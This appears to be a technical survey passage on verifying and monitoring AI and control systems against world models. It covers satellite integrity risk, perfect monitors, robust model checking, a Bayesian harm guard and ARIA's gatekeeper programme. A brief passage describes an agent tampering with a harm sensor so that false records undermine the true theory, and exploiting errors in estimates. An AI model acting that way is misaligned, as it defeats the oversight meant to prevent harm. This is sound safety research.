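These add up to 3.2 · 10⁻⁸, so the receiver can stop there. It counts every unmonitored fault as a hazardous error, which uses 32% of the budget. The subgroup reserves 98% of the remainder, about 6.7 · 10⁻⁸, for vertical errors.

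The single-satellite faults have a total prior probability of 1.6 · 10⁻⁴. Dividing 6.7 · 10⁻⁸ by this gives a permitted missed-detection probability of about 4.2 · 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,400. (The risk of a hazardous error with no fault is negligible here.) For a normal distribution, this is 3.34 standard deviations. If T is 12 metres and σ is 4 metres for every hypothesis, the vertical error stays within 12 + 3.34 · 4 ≈ 25 metres at the required risk. This distance, the *protection level*, is below 35 metres, so the approach can go ahead.

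In this example, the prior probability of a single fault has little effect on the protection level. Even if exactly one satellite were certain to be faulty, the level would rise only to about 33 metres. The priors matter much more for the faults that the receiver does not monitor. If each satellite were faulty with probability 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵, two or more faults would have a probability of about 1.2 · 10⁻⁶, twelve times the budget, and a receiver still using 10⁻⁵ would not monitor them.

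The algorithm has an optional check for faults outside its list, which measures how badly all the distances fit together. If the fit is much worse than expected but none of the tests for specific faults has raised an alert, the subgroup takes this as a sign of an unlisted fault and no longer counts the protection level as valid. The check can detect some of the unanalysed failures whose probability is ρ, but nobody has calculated how often it would miss one.

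### Where the fault probabilities come from

Older receivers used fixed values for the satellites' fault rates. According to the *ARAIM report*, an independent network of ground stations is to observe the satellites, detect faults and supply updated values, which are broadcast to the aircraft. The subgroup's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* notes that with vertical guidance, an undetected error is classed as "hazardous" instead of "major". *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019) stresses that the broadcast values must describe the satellites' true behaviour conservatively, or the algorithm loses its guarantee.

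These values rest on a service record that contains few faults. Alonso Alonso, in *Galileo broadcast ephemeris and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM*, counted two faults in five years, which gives an estimate far below the value the service has committed to. With only two events, the true rate could still be about three times the estimate at 95% confidence. The count also depends on how a fault is defined. With a threshold of 25.04 metres, it doubles to four, though the estimate still meets the commitment.

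In *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023), six groups compared their implementations of the reference algorithm. Such comparisons can find programming errors but cannot show that a broadcast fault probability is right.

False alerts have a separate budget because they interrupt the approach. The integrity risk covers only errors without an alert, so it has no term like β, the probability of harm after the fallback takes over. Anyone who uses the integrity risk has to show separately that the aircraft can safely break off its approach.

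### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which the failure rates of two redundant channels can validly be multiplied, which is normally wrong. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on at most one in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might claim that its design contains no faults.

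Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has two steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
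2. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and does not vary between demands. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. So P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A · p_B.

The first step assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the bound holds even if some demands are difficult for both channels. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

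Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the developers were careful, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or careless, with p_A = 0.0019 and p_B = 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 0.00001. But the average of the two products is 0.000018, because a careless team makes both channels worse.

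Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They therefore set aside a probability C that a common cause makes the system certain to fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · p_A · p_B.

For C they suggest 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. With the values above, the bound is about 2 · 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from C. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, and almost all of the bound would come from C.

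*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) does not assume that the beliefs are independent. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This does not give her a probability of failure, because the other 15% is unaccounted for.

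### A simple monitor with a proof of its own

Littlewood and Rushby apply the same reasoning to a monitor that watches a complex system and can raise an alarm. If the system violates a safety requirement at rate F and the monitor is imperfect with probability p_B, undetected violations occur at a rate of at most

M₁ + F · p_B,

where M₁ is the rate of failures in parts that the two share, such as sensors. If F is one in a million hours and p_B is one in a thousand, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if a shared sensor causes an undetected failure once in 100 million hours, the total is eleven times as high.

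They consider values of p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for simple software that engineers have formally verified. If a final test reveals a single failure, the monitor is not perfect and the engineers must replace it. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that machine-learning models can qualify as perfect, because failures in such models are "too easy to find". This would restrict the claim of perfection to the monitor, with the learned component as the complex channel.

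The robot's alarm on cell 3 is a good candidate, because the monitor only compares one measured position with one number. If the monitor's software has a one in a thousand chance of being imperfect, the risk in the usual wind falls from 13.4% to at most 0.0134%, provided that the position sensor is accurate and locking the wheels always works. Even in an environment where the robot is certain to reach the drop, the risk is at most one in a thousand. This bound depends on a judgement about the software rather than on the world model.

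The argument fails at its first step for a betting monitor, which can miss a failure without being imperfect. Even if its software is flawless, its alarm can come too late.

A monitor that works exactly as specified can also test the wrong property. In 1997, the Airbus A300 flying American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. One of its monitors was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

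In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have given a much earlier warning. They describe monitored properties as internal models of an external reality, and these models may fit better in some situations than in others. Their p_B therefore does not cover the risk that the monitored property is a poor sign of danger.

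### Comparing the sources of the numbers

| Method | Prior probability of a failure | Probability of missing it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruchkin and colleagues | the mix of faults in the validation runs | calibration on the same runs | operation resembles those runs, and the independence conditions hold |
| ARAIM | the satellites' service record | calculated from the errors of healthy satellites | the list of faults is complete enough, and healthy errors stay within their limits |
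| Littlewood and Rushby | tests of the complex channel | a judgement that the simple channel may contain a fault | the property matches the danger, and C covers common causes |

The methods differ greatly in how small a risk they can support. Ruchkin and colleagues report calibration errors of about 0.1, Littlewood and Rushby's example gives a failure probability of 2 · 10⁻⁵, and ARAIM's target is 10⁻⁷ per approach. Such a low target is feasible partly because many similar satellites share one service record, which ground stations can check independently. The receiver also has more measurements than it needs, so it can leave out a suspected satellite and still calculate a position. The robot's engineer has no such record, and if she leaves out the suspected assumption, her proof no longer gives a bound.

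## Switching on an alarm or verifying against every plausible model

An engineer who has no record of how often her modelling assumptions fail can still prepare for a failure in two ways. With *test-and-switch*, she proves safety for one precise model and has a monitor hand control to the fallback when evidence against that model builds up. She can instead prove safety for every model she considers plausible. These models form a *credal set*, a set of probability models that are all treated as possible, with no weights on them. If the true model is in the set, the proof applies from the robot's first move, and the robot needs neither an alarm nor a fallback.

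### One step of a proof against a whole set

A band such as 0.65 to 0.85 contains infinitely many models, so a verifier can't check them one by one. The standard solution extends *value iteration*, which *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes for known probabilities. Value iteration starts by giving harmful states the value 1 and all others the value 0. In each round, every state that isn't harmful receives the average of its successors' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each. After i rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching harm within i steps.

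An *interval Markov decision process* specifies only a lower and an upper limit for each probability. *Robust value iteration* therefore uses the highest average that the limits allow. If the robot can choose between actions, it takes the one whose worst case is best:

V_new(x) = min over actions a, max over admissible p, of Σ p(y) · V(y).

On the thirteen-cell line, the robot always tries to move left and slips with probability at most 0.35. In the first round, cell 12 gets the value 0.35 · 1 + 0.65 · 0 = 0.35. In the second, cell 11 gets 0.35 · 0.35 ≈ 0.12. In the third, cell 12 rises to 0.35 + 0.65 · 0.12 ≈ 0.43. Further rounds bring cell 12 towards 0.54 and the starting cell towards the 2.4% found earlier.

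With more than two outcomes, the worst case takes a few more steps to compute. Suppose the robot can also stay where it is, and the limits are 0.60–0.85 for a successful move, 0.05–0.15 for staying and 0.10–0.30 for a slip. The verifier first gives every outcome its lower limit, which leaves 0.25 to distribute, and then adds as much as it can to the most dangerous outcome. The slip gets 0.20, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.30, and staying gets the remaining 0.05. With the values above, cell 12 gets 0.60 · 0.12 + 0.10 · 0.43 + 0.30 · 1 ≈ 0.42. Kurečka and colleagues use the same greedy rule to keep their bets fair.

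These values approach the answer from below, so a verifier that stops early understates the harm. A similar but more involved calculation gives the upper bounds that a safety proof needs.

Robust value iteration also assumes *rectangularity*, meaning that the environment can choose the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. This can be far too pessimistic when one cause affects all the probabilities. Suppose the robot tries to move left or right at random, and its moves succeed with an unknown probability between 0.65 and 0.85 that is the same in both directions. Whatever that probability is, half of all moves go right, so from the middle of the thirteen-cell line the robot reaches the drop with probability 50%. Robust value iteration gives a bound of 92%, because it uses a success probability of 0.65 for moves to the left and 0.85 for moves to the right, which no single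 model in the set does. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) notes that probabilities are commonly linked in this way, for example when the progress of patients in different states of health depends on shared genetic factors. When they are linked, the step-by-step calculation generally no longer gives the exact worst case.

### What a wider set costs

For the robot on the endless line, which always moves left, the worst case is the lowest success probability in the set. The next table compares sets with different lowest values. The monitor has α = 5%, the bettor knows the wind and places the fastest-growing bet, and the fallback stops the robot at once. The storm lowers the success probability from 0.55 in the usual wind to 0.45, so the robot is certain to reach the drop unless something stops it. The accident figures come from the path-counting method used for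 the monitor's delay, not from the literature.

| Lowest success probability in the set | Proved bound on harm | Average moves to the alarm in the wind | Accidents before an alarm in the wind | Accidents before an alarm in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.000017 | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.00021 | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 0.00205 | 141 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.017 | 580 | about 10% | 4.8% |
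| 0.55 | 0.134 | none due | 13.4% | 100% |

Each time the set is widened, fewer environments fall outside it, but the bound gets weaker and the alarm comes later, as with the band from 0.65 to 0.85. Once the set includes the wind, the proof is correct again and gives the true risk of 13.4%, but the robot is no safer than it was without a monitor. With the narrow model, the alarm would have stopped the robot every time.

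The storm shows a less obvious drawback of the widest set. A slip followed by a success leaves the bettor's wealth unchanged, and she has only 6.1 times her starting capital when the robot reaches the last cell before the drop. Other bets can't do much better, because any path to that cell is only 6.1 times as likely in the storm as at the edge of the set. A monitor with α = 5% can therefore raise an alarm in time in at most about 30% of runs in the storm. No valid monitor can catch every accident once the proved bound exceeds α. Here, the robot reaches the drop in 13.4% of runs in an environment that the engineer has declared acceptable, and the monitor may raise an alarm in only 5% of runs there.

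A monitor on a moderately wide band, such as the one that reaches down to 0.65, combines the two designs, because the proof covers small errors and the alarm handles larger ones.

### Sets that shrink with data

The engineer doesn't have to fix the width of the set in advance. Kueffner and colleagues describe programs that sample a system, infer intervals for its transition probabilities, compute bounds by robust value iteration, and sample again if the bounds are too far apart. In six earlier papers, such programs reused the whole error allowance for every new set of intervals. This is the same mistake as repeatedly testing clinical data at the 5% level as it accumulates, and it invalidates the papers' proofs of correctness.

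Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences instead, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every set in the sequence contains the true probabilities. One construction runs a betting test against every candidate probability and keeps those the test has not rejected. In the experiments, the new implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

Suppose our robot's slip probability is the same in every cell, and exactly a quarter of its moves so far have been slips. With δ = 5% and a bettor who initially considers all slip rates equally likely, the set shrinks as follows:

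| Moves observed | Highest slip probability still in the set | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.404 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.301 | 0.00022 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.000041 |

The bound fails if the set of plausible models excludes the true one, so an overall probability of harm must also include δ. A δ of 5% would make up almost all of that total, but lowering δ to one in a million raises the bound after 10,000 moves only from 0.000041 to 0.000068.

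The method relies on three conditions that a deployed robot may not meet:

- The probabilities must stay the same throughout, and the outcomes of an action in a given state must be independent of each other. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.
- The engineer must know which transitions are possible at all, or at least the lower limit on transition probabilities that Fischer's monitor also needs.
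- The program must be able to start again after each sampled path, and it deliberately explores unsafe states. To learn how often the robot slips on cell 12, it has to put the robot on cell 12, next to the drop. This is acceptable in a simulator or on a test track.

The first condition matters most here. If the wind rises after 10,000 calm moves, the set still excludes slip probabilities above 0.267, so the proof gives a risk of 0.000041 when the true risk is 0.134. More data doesn't correct this quickly, because the calm moves dominate the average. However, the sets from different times eventually have no value in common. If the slip probability were constant, this would happen with probability at most δ, so the engineer can use it as an alarm. Here, the alarm goes off after roughly 2,000 windy moves.

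### Starting from the worst case

Wang and Si combine a set of models with a test in the opposite order. Their controller starts with the best policy for the worst model in the set and tests that model. If the test rejects that model, the controller switches to an algorithm that learns a better policy from experience. An alarm is a good sign in this design because every other model in the set allows at least as much reward.

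Wang and Si aim for a high average reward over an endless run, not a low probability of harm. They compare the total reward with the total achievable under the worst model. A controller that learns from the start typically falls short of that total by an amount that grows with the square root of time, because it has to keep exploring. On average, their policy never falls short by more than a constant.

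It works in stages that double in length, starting at 2 steps, and the false-alarm level becomes stricter with each stage. In one version, stage j lasts 2ʲ steps and has a false-alarm level of 4⁻ʲ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a false alarm in stage j loses at most 2ʲ in reward, and the expected loss is at most 2⁻ʲ. Over all stages, this adds up to at most 1. The stricter levels barely delay a justified alarm, because the expected delay grows with the logarithm of the inverse level, and therefore in proportion to j, while the stage length doubles each time.

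The guarantee requires one fixed true model throughout the run and *weak communication*, which roughly means that the controller can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. Wang and Si show why the second condition is needed with a small example. A controller must choose between two actions, one leading to a state with reward 1 forever and the other to a state with reward 0 forever, without knowing which is which. It can choose only once and has nothing to learn from beforehand, so every policy loses at least half of the attainable reward in at least one of the two possible environments. The drop is also a state that the controller can't leave, so the guarantee does not apply to our robot.

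An engineer who borrowed the design for safety would also have to reverse the monitor's priorities, so that avoiding false alarms mattered more than avoiding missed ones. A missed alarm would keep the controller cautious for longer than necessary, while a false alarm would end the caution even though the worst case is true. Even a justified alarm would show only that the worst model is wrong, and the true environment might lie outside the set of models and be even more dangerous.

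### Keeping the models that the evidence supports

A far-fetched model in a credal set counts as much as a well-supported one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use weights to decide which models belong in the set, but not to average their predictions. They compare the models to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote will miss a danger if the majority is wrong about it. The highest estimate of harm can't be too low, but it may come from a model that the evidence has almost ruled out.

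Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give each theory a prior probability before any data arrive.
2. After each observation, update these to posterior probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction κ of the total for all theories down to and including it in the ranking.
4. Before each action, take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. Reject the action if this exceeds a chosen limit.

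If κ is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. Like the monitors, the proof uses Ville's inequality. While the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability cannot grow on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory stays above the cut-off. The observations need not be independent, and the probabilities may change over time if the true theory describes the change.

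For the robot, suppose the engineer considers two theories, calm weather with a prior of 99% and the usual wind with a prior of 1%. With δ = 5%, κ must be just under 0.0005. The wind is in the set at the start, so the bound on the probability of reaching the drop is 0.134. If the weather is calm, the evidence removes the wind from the set after about 35 moves, and the bound falls to the much lower value for calm weather. If the wind is real, the bound covers it from the first move, whereas a monitor of the calm model would need about 32 moves on average to react.

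The bound holds only if the true theory has a positive prior, and the engineer needs to know a lower limit on that prior to choose κ. To cover a theory with a prior of one in a billion, she needs a κ of about 5 · 10⁻¹¹, which keeps the wind theory in the set for about 220 calm moves instead of 35. Some theories can't be ruled out in time. "Calm until move 1,000, then wind" predicts the same first 1,000 moves as the calm theory, so those moves provide no evidence against it. If κ is small enough to cover this theory, the bound includes its risk throughout.

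Caution can also prevent the robot from learning. If the engineer allows a risk of at most 1%, the procedure rejects the robot's first move. A robot with locked wheels observes no slips, so the wind stays plausible forever. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The test used a simulated gambling machine with ten actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. If any single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the run ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Each run lasted at most 25 actions, with 10,000 runs per setting.

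With κ close to 0, the procedure rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With κ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a simpler rule that averages the estimates of all theories by posterior probability. But the theorem gives a guarantee here only if κ is below 1/1,024, so it doesn't cover most of the useful settings.

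Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the highest estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For large κ, this happened far more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for fairly safe actions. For actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, the estimate was usually too low, so a good overall rate can hide failures on dangerous actions.

Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the risk of a whole run. Even with a guard that used the true theory, the machine often exploded when the guard allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action carried the full 10% risk, 93% of runs would end in an explosion.

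Sometimes two theories differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when a sensor *records* harm. They agree while the sensor works, so the evidence can't distinguish them, and a small enough κ keeps both in the set. If the true theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the procedure can reject the first attempt to tamper. But once tampering succeeds, the false records count as evidence against the true theory.

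All of this assumes exact posterior probabilities. For realistic sets of theories, Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate these probabilities, and they ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates.

### Which errors deserve an alarm

The best argument for verifying against a set of models is that it covers dangers that give no warning, such as the catastrophe whose true rate is one in 100,000 steps rather than the modelled one in a billion. If the engineer's set includes the higher rate, she knows before deployment that she can't show that the system is safe. The same applies to hidden quantities, such as the temperature of wax without a thermometer, if she includes the dangerous values.

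Test-and-switch works better when the model's error is large and visible. It can also respond to environments that nobody listed, as long as the observations differ from the model's predictions in a way the bettors can learn. Set-based verification without a monitor cannot detect when the true environment lies outside the set.

When both designs can handle an error, the choice between them depends largely on β, the bound on harm after the fallback takes over. Suppose β is 1%. If the robot's moves succeed with probability 0.65, its risk without intervention is about 0.2%, so a monitor that correctly rejects the value 0.75 and switches to the fallback may make the robot less safe. In the usual wind, the risk without intervention is 13.4%, so switching is clearly better.

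The calculations above suggest a rule for choosing the width of the set, though it is not a published result. The set should contain the environments in which carrying on is safer than switching, and the monitor should watch for the rest. From the robot's starting position, the two options are equally safe when the success probability p satisfies ((1 − p)/p)¹⁰ = β. This gives p = 0.61 for β = 1% and p = 0.67 for a better fallback with β = 0.1%, so a better fallback allows a narrower set.

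β must also hold in the wind, so the fallback needs a proof against its own wide set of models. This proof is often easier than the main controller's because a simple action requires less modeling. For example, to prove that locked wheels hold the robot in place, the engineer needs an upper limit on wind force and a lower limit on friction, but no slip probability.

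## World-model checking in guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's gatekeeper

The robot's world model fits on one line, but a model of an electricity grid would be far larger, and building it, proving safety against it and monitoring it would take a research programme. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named a family of proposals for such work *guaranteed safe AI*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, started a programme that year to build one version, a *gatekeeper* that lets an AI system act only within proved limits.

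### A guarantee relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guaranteed safe system from three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification. A requirement that nobody gets hurt needs a world model to connect the system's output to injuries, whereas a ban on certain words in the output doesn't.

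Their definition sets three conditions:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model".
3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and overestimates them where feasible.

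A system can have a flawless proof and still fail the third condition because somebody forgot a hazard.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank both world models and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. The scale for models starts with assumptions that are only implicit in the training data. It then rises through learned black-box simulators, learned causal models that people test against scientific ones, and models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. The scale for verifiers runs from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for people to read. The two scales are separate, so an engineer could have a perfect proof about a black-box simulator.

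They want the model to include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee, and they want its relevant parts to be "auditable or monitorable at run time". Because nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each one, as with a credal set.

They write that after deployment it "might be desirable to monitor the AI system at runtime" for signs that the model is inaccurate, and to disable the system if any appear. They also call for a trustworthy backup system, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. In their self-driving car example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with "weaker assumptions about the operating environment". This is close to the requirement that β, the bound on harm after the fallback takes over, not rely on the model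 under test. They do not propose a particular test, a false-alarm level or a deadline for the alarm.

They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period leaves less to prove. However, renewal helps against model errors only if someone re-examines the model, because otherwise the verifier repeats the same calculation and gets the same wrong answer.

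### How the gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original thesis of ARIA's programme. He describes the gatekeeper as "a targeted AI" that has to understand what an agent's actions would do in the real world and to keep the agent within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, one of his suggested applications, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. *Modelling.* Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. Teams of people audit the model, because it has to "serve as a root of trust for the system's certification".
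2. *Proposing.* A neural network trained for the task proposes actions, for example how much power each station should supply.
3. *Proving.* Another AI system searches for a proof that if a stated condition holds now, the probability of a stated later outcome lies within a certain range. A small, formally verified program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it.
4. *Operating.* The network controls the grid, and a more cautious backup policy stands ready.

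The thesis describes two checks during operation. In one design, a fast verifier runs alongside the network and tests its actions against the model, and the backup takes over "when safety verification of the high-performance policy fails". The other check is "run-time monitoring of whether the incoming data is consistent with the mathematical model". Dalrymple wants this monitoring to focus on the claims that the safety proof uses, which is also the idea behind monitoring a certificate.

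The robot example shows why a system with a fast verifier still needs a monitor of the model. Suppose the verifier allows a move only while the proved risk of ever reaching the drop is at most 1%. The proved risk from k cells away is (1/3)ᵏ, so the verifier approves moves from five cells away (0.4%) and rejects them from four (1.2%). But in the usual wind, the true risk from five cells away is 37%, about 90 times the proved risk.

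Like the alarm on cell 3, the rejection at four cells still comes before the fall because the limit on proved risk is a threshold on the certificate's value. The rejection can save the robot if the position reading is right and the brakes hold in the wind. But if the model omits a hole 40 cells to the left, the verifier approves every move towards the hole.

Dalrymple wants the monitoring "to spot potentially safety-relevant anomalies" and lists it among the tools for human users. The thesis does not specify how large a disagreement counts as an anomaly, how many false alarms are acceptable, how soon an alarm must come, or whether an anomaly triggers the backup policy. It names a failed verification as the trigger, but a verifier with a wrong model may keep approving actions. The backup is supposed to have stronger guarantees "in a wider variety of situations", but the thesis does not require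 a proof that avoids the suspect parts of the model. It also has no procedure for returning the main system to service after an anomaly.

### Proving safety again after an alarm

The obvious procedure is to have the fallback keep the system safe while the model is repaired, safety is proved again and the monitor is restarted. What follows is derived from definitions in earlier sections and is not a published protocol.

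The old guarantee may not hold under a repaired model. If the robot's engineer learns that moves succeed with probability 0.55, the best bound she can prove for the old policy is 13.4%. To restore the original bound of 0.000017 in this wind, she would have to start the robot 55 cells from the drop instead of ten. Otherwise she needs a different policy, or the fallback has to keep control of the robot.

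If she finds a proof, she must choose a false-alarm level for the new monitor. Suppose she uses 5% every time and goes through 20 models by regular renewal, all of them correct. If each monitor has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A false alarm is also more harmful here than before, because it may lead her to replace a correct model with a wrong one.

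To keep the overall level at α, she gives the jth model a level αⱼ, with the levels summing to at most α. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm against the jth model to αⱼ, whatever happened earlier. By the union bound, the probability of *any* false alarm is then at most α₁ + α₂ + …, however many models she goes through. For example, she can use the levels αⱼ = α/(j(j+1)), which sum to exactly α over an infinite sequence.

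Each new monitor then needs more evidence than the one before. The table uses α = 5%. It assumes that each new error is as hard to detect as the usual wind is for a bettor who knows the wind and bets against the band from 0.65 to 0.85.

| Model | False-alarm level | Wealth needed for an alarm | Average moves to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 174 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 226 |
| 5th | 0.17% | 600 | 302 |
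| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 363 |

Sharing α does not limit the other terms of the error sum. Each proof adds its own ε and each takeover adds at most β, so an engineer who expects ten repairs has to allow for the error from all ten.

#### Old data and new evidence

If the engineer repairs the model using the record that led to the alarm, she cannot use the same record as evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the record contains ten moves from each of 14 cells, all in the same wind, and she sets each cell's slip probability to the share of slips observed there. The new model is wrong in almost every cell because ten moves are too few, but it fits the record better than the true probability does. A bettor who knew the true probability and bet against this model on the old record would typically end up with about a thousandth of her money, while the same bets on new moves would gain money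 on average.

The record is also atypical because it ends when the alarm is raised. With the fastest bet against the plain model and a threshold of 20, six slips in a row are enough to raise an alarm, even in calm weather. An engineer who estimated the slip rate from those six moves would get 100%.

The engineer can use old data to choose the new model and the new bets. But the bettor must restart with a wealth of 1, and only observations made after the model and the bet are fixed can change that wealth. Fresh observations may be scarce, because a robot with locked wheels produces no data about slipping. The engineer may need to run test moves somewhere safe, which help only if conditions there match those where the robot will operate.

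#### The time a proof takes

The robot has no valid proof from the moment the model fails until a new proof about an accurate model is complete. Suppose the weather changes every 1,000 hours, the alarm takes two hours, and the repair and the new proof take 48. The robot then has no valid proof for 50 of every 1,000 hours, or 5% of the time. The old policy is still in control for the first two of those hours and the fallback is in control for the other 48, so β has to cover two full days. Locked wheels may hold that long, but a drone can't hover for two days.

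A slow proof can also be out of date by the time it is finished. If the weather changed at random, once every 48 hours on average, there would be about a 63% chance of it changing again before a 48-hour repair was complete. The engineer can test the repaired model on new observations while the proof is being written. She can also prepare proofs for several models in advance.

Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 includes work that could shorten the wait. She wants proof-checking to be incremental, so that "adding new facts doesn't force re-checking the entire database". After an alarm, however, the engineer often has to *change* an assumption. Proofs that don't use that assumption remain valid, but the engineer has to redo those that do, probably including the safety proof.

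### Can a sound model of an open setting be useful?

All of this assumes the model is *sound*, meaning that it allows everything the real environment might do. Critics doubt that anyone can write a sound model of an open setting that still gives a useful bound. They ask, for instance, what a sound model of human psychology would look like, and how to specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology.

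A wider model gives a weaker bound. In the earlier robot example, once the band includes a success probability of 0.50, the proved bound on the probability of ever reaching the drop is 100%. The same can happen when a model allows for every possible human action. If any pedestrian might step in front of a car at any moment, hardly any way of driving through a town passes the verifier.

Defenders reply that a model has to be true but need not be exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Similarly, they argue, we could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. We would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it is sound only if a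 virus has no other way in, such as through several proteins acting together.

Another example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Defenders acknowledge that this simplification has no proven error limit, but suggest that a monitor could detect deviations and switch to a backup controller. This is a weaker claim than soundness, because the monitor has to detect errors that the model was supposed to rule out, and someone has to supply a bound on m(d), the probability that the monitor misses them.

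Critics welcome runtime monitoring but say it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed" but not a good one to the design, because the safety proof depends on the world model being accurate, and a monitor can test that.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But people may be unable to audit the model that makes such a system dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, particularly in models of human behaviour. They also point out that every other approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

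The two sides disagree less about closed settings. Defenders accept that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that science understands well. Dalrymple set similar limits on the first demonstrations, which had to concern phenomena "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Critics answer that these limits weaken the case for urgency, because general-purpose AI systems are the ones that make guarantees seem necessary. They also want a working demonstration before they believe in the approach.

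### What became of the gatekeeper

ARIA's programme was meant to provide such a demonstration. In April 2025, nine teams were to work on quantitative guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and modelled its processes mathematically.

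That November, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work to the programme's software tools.

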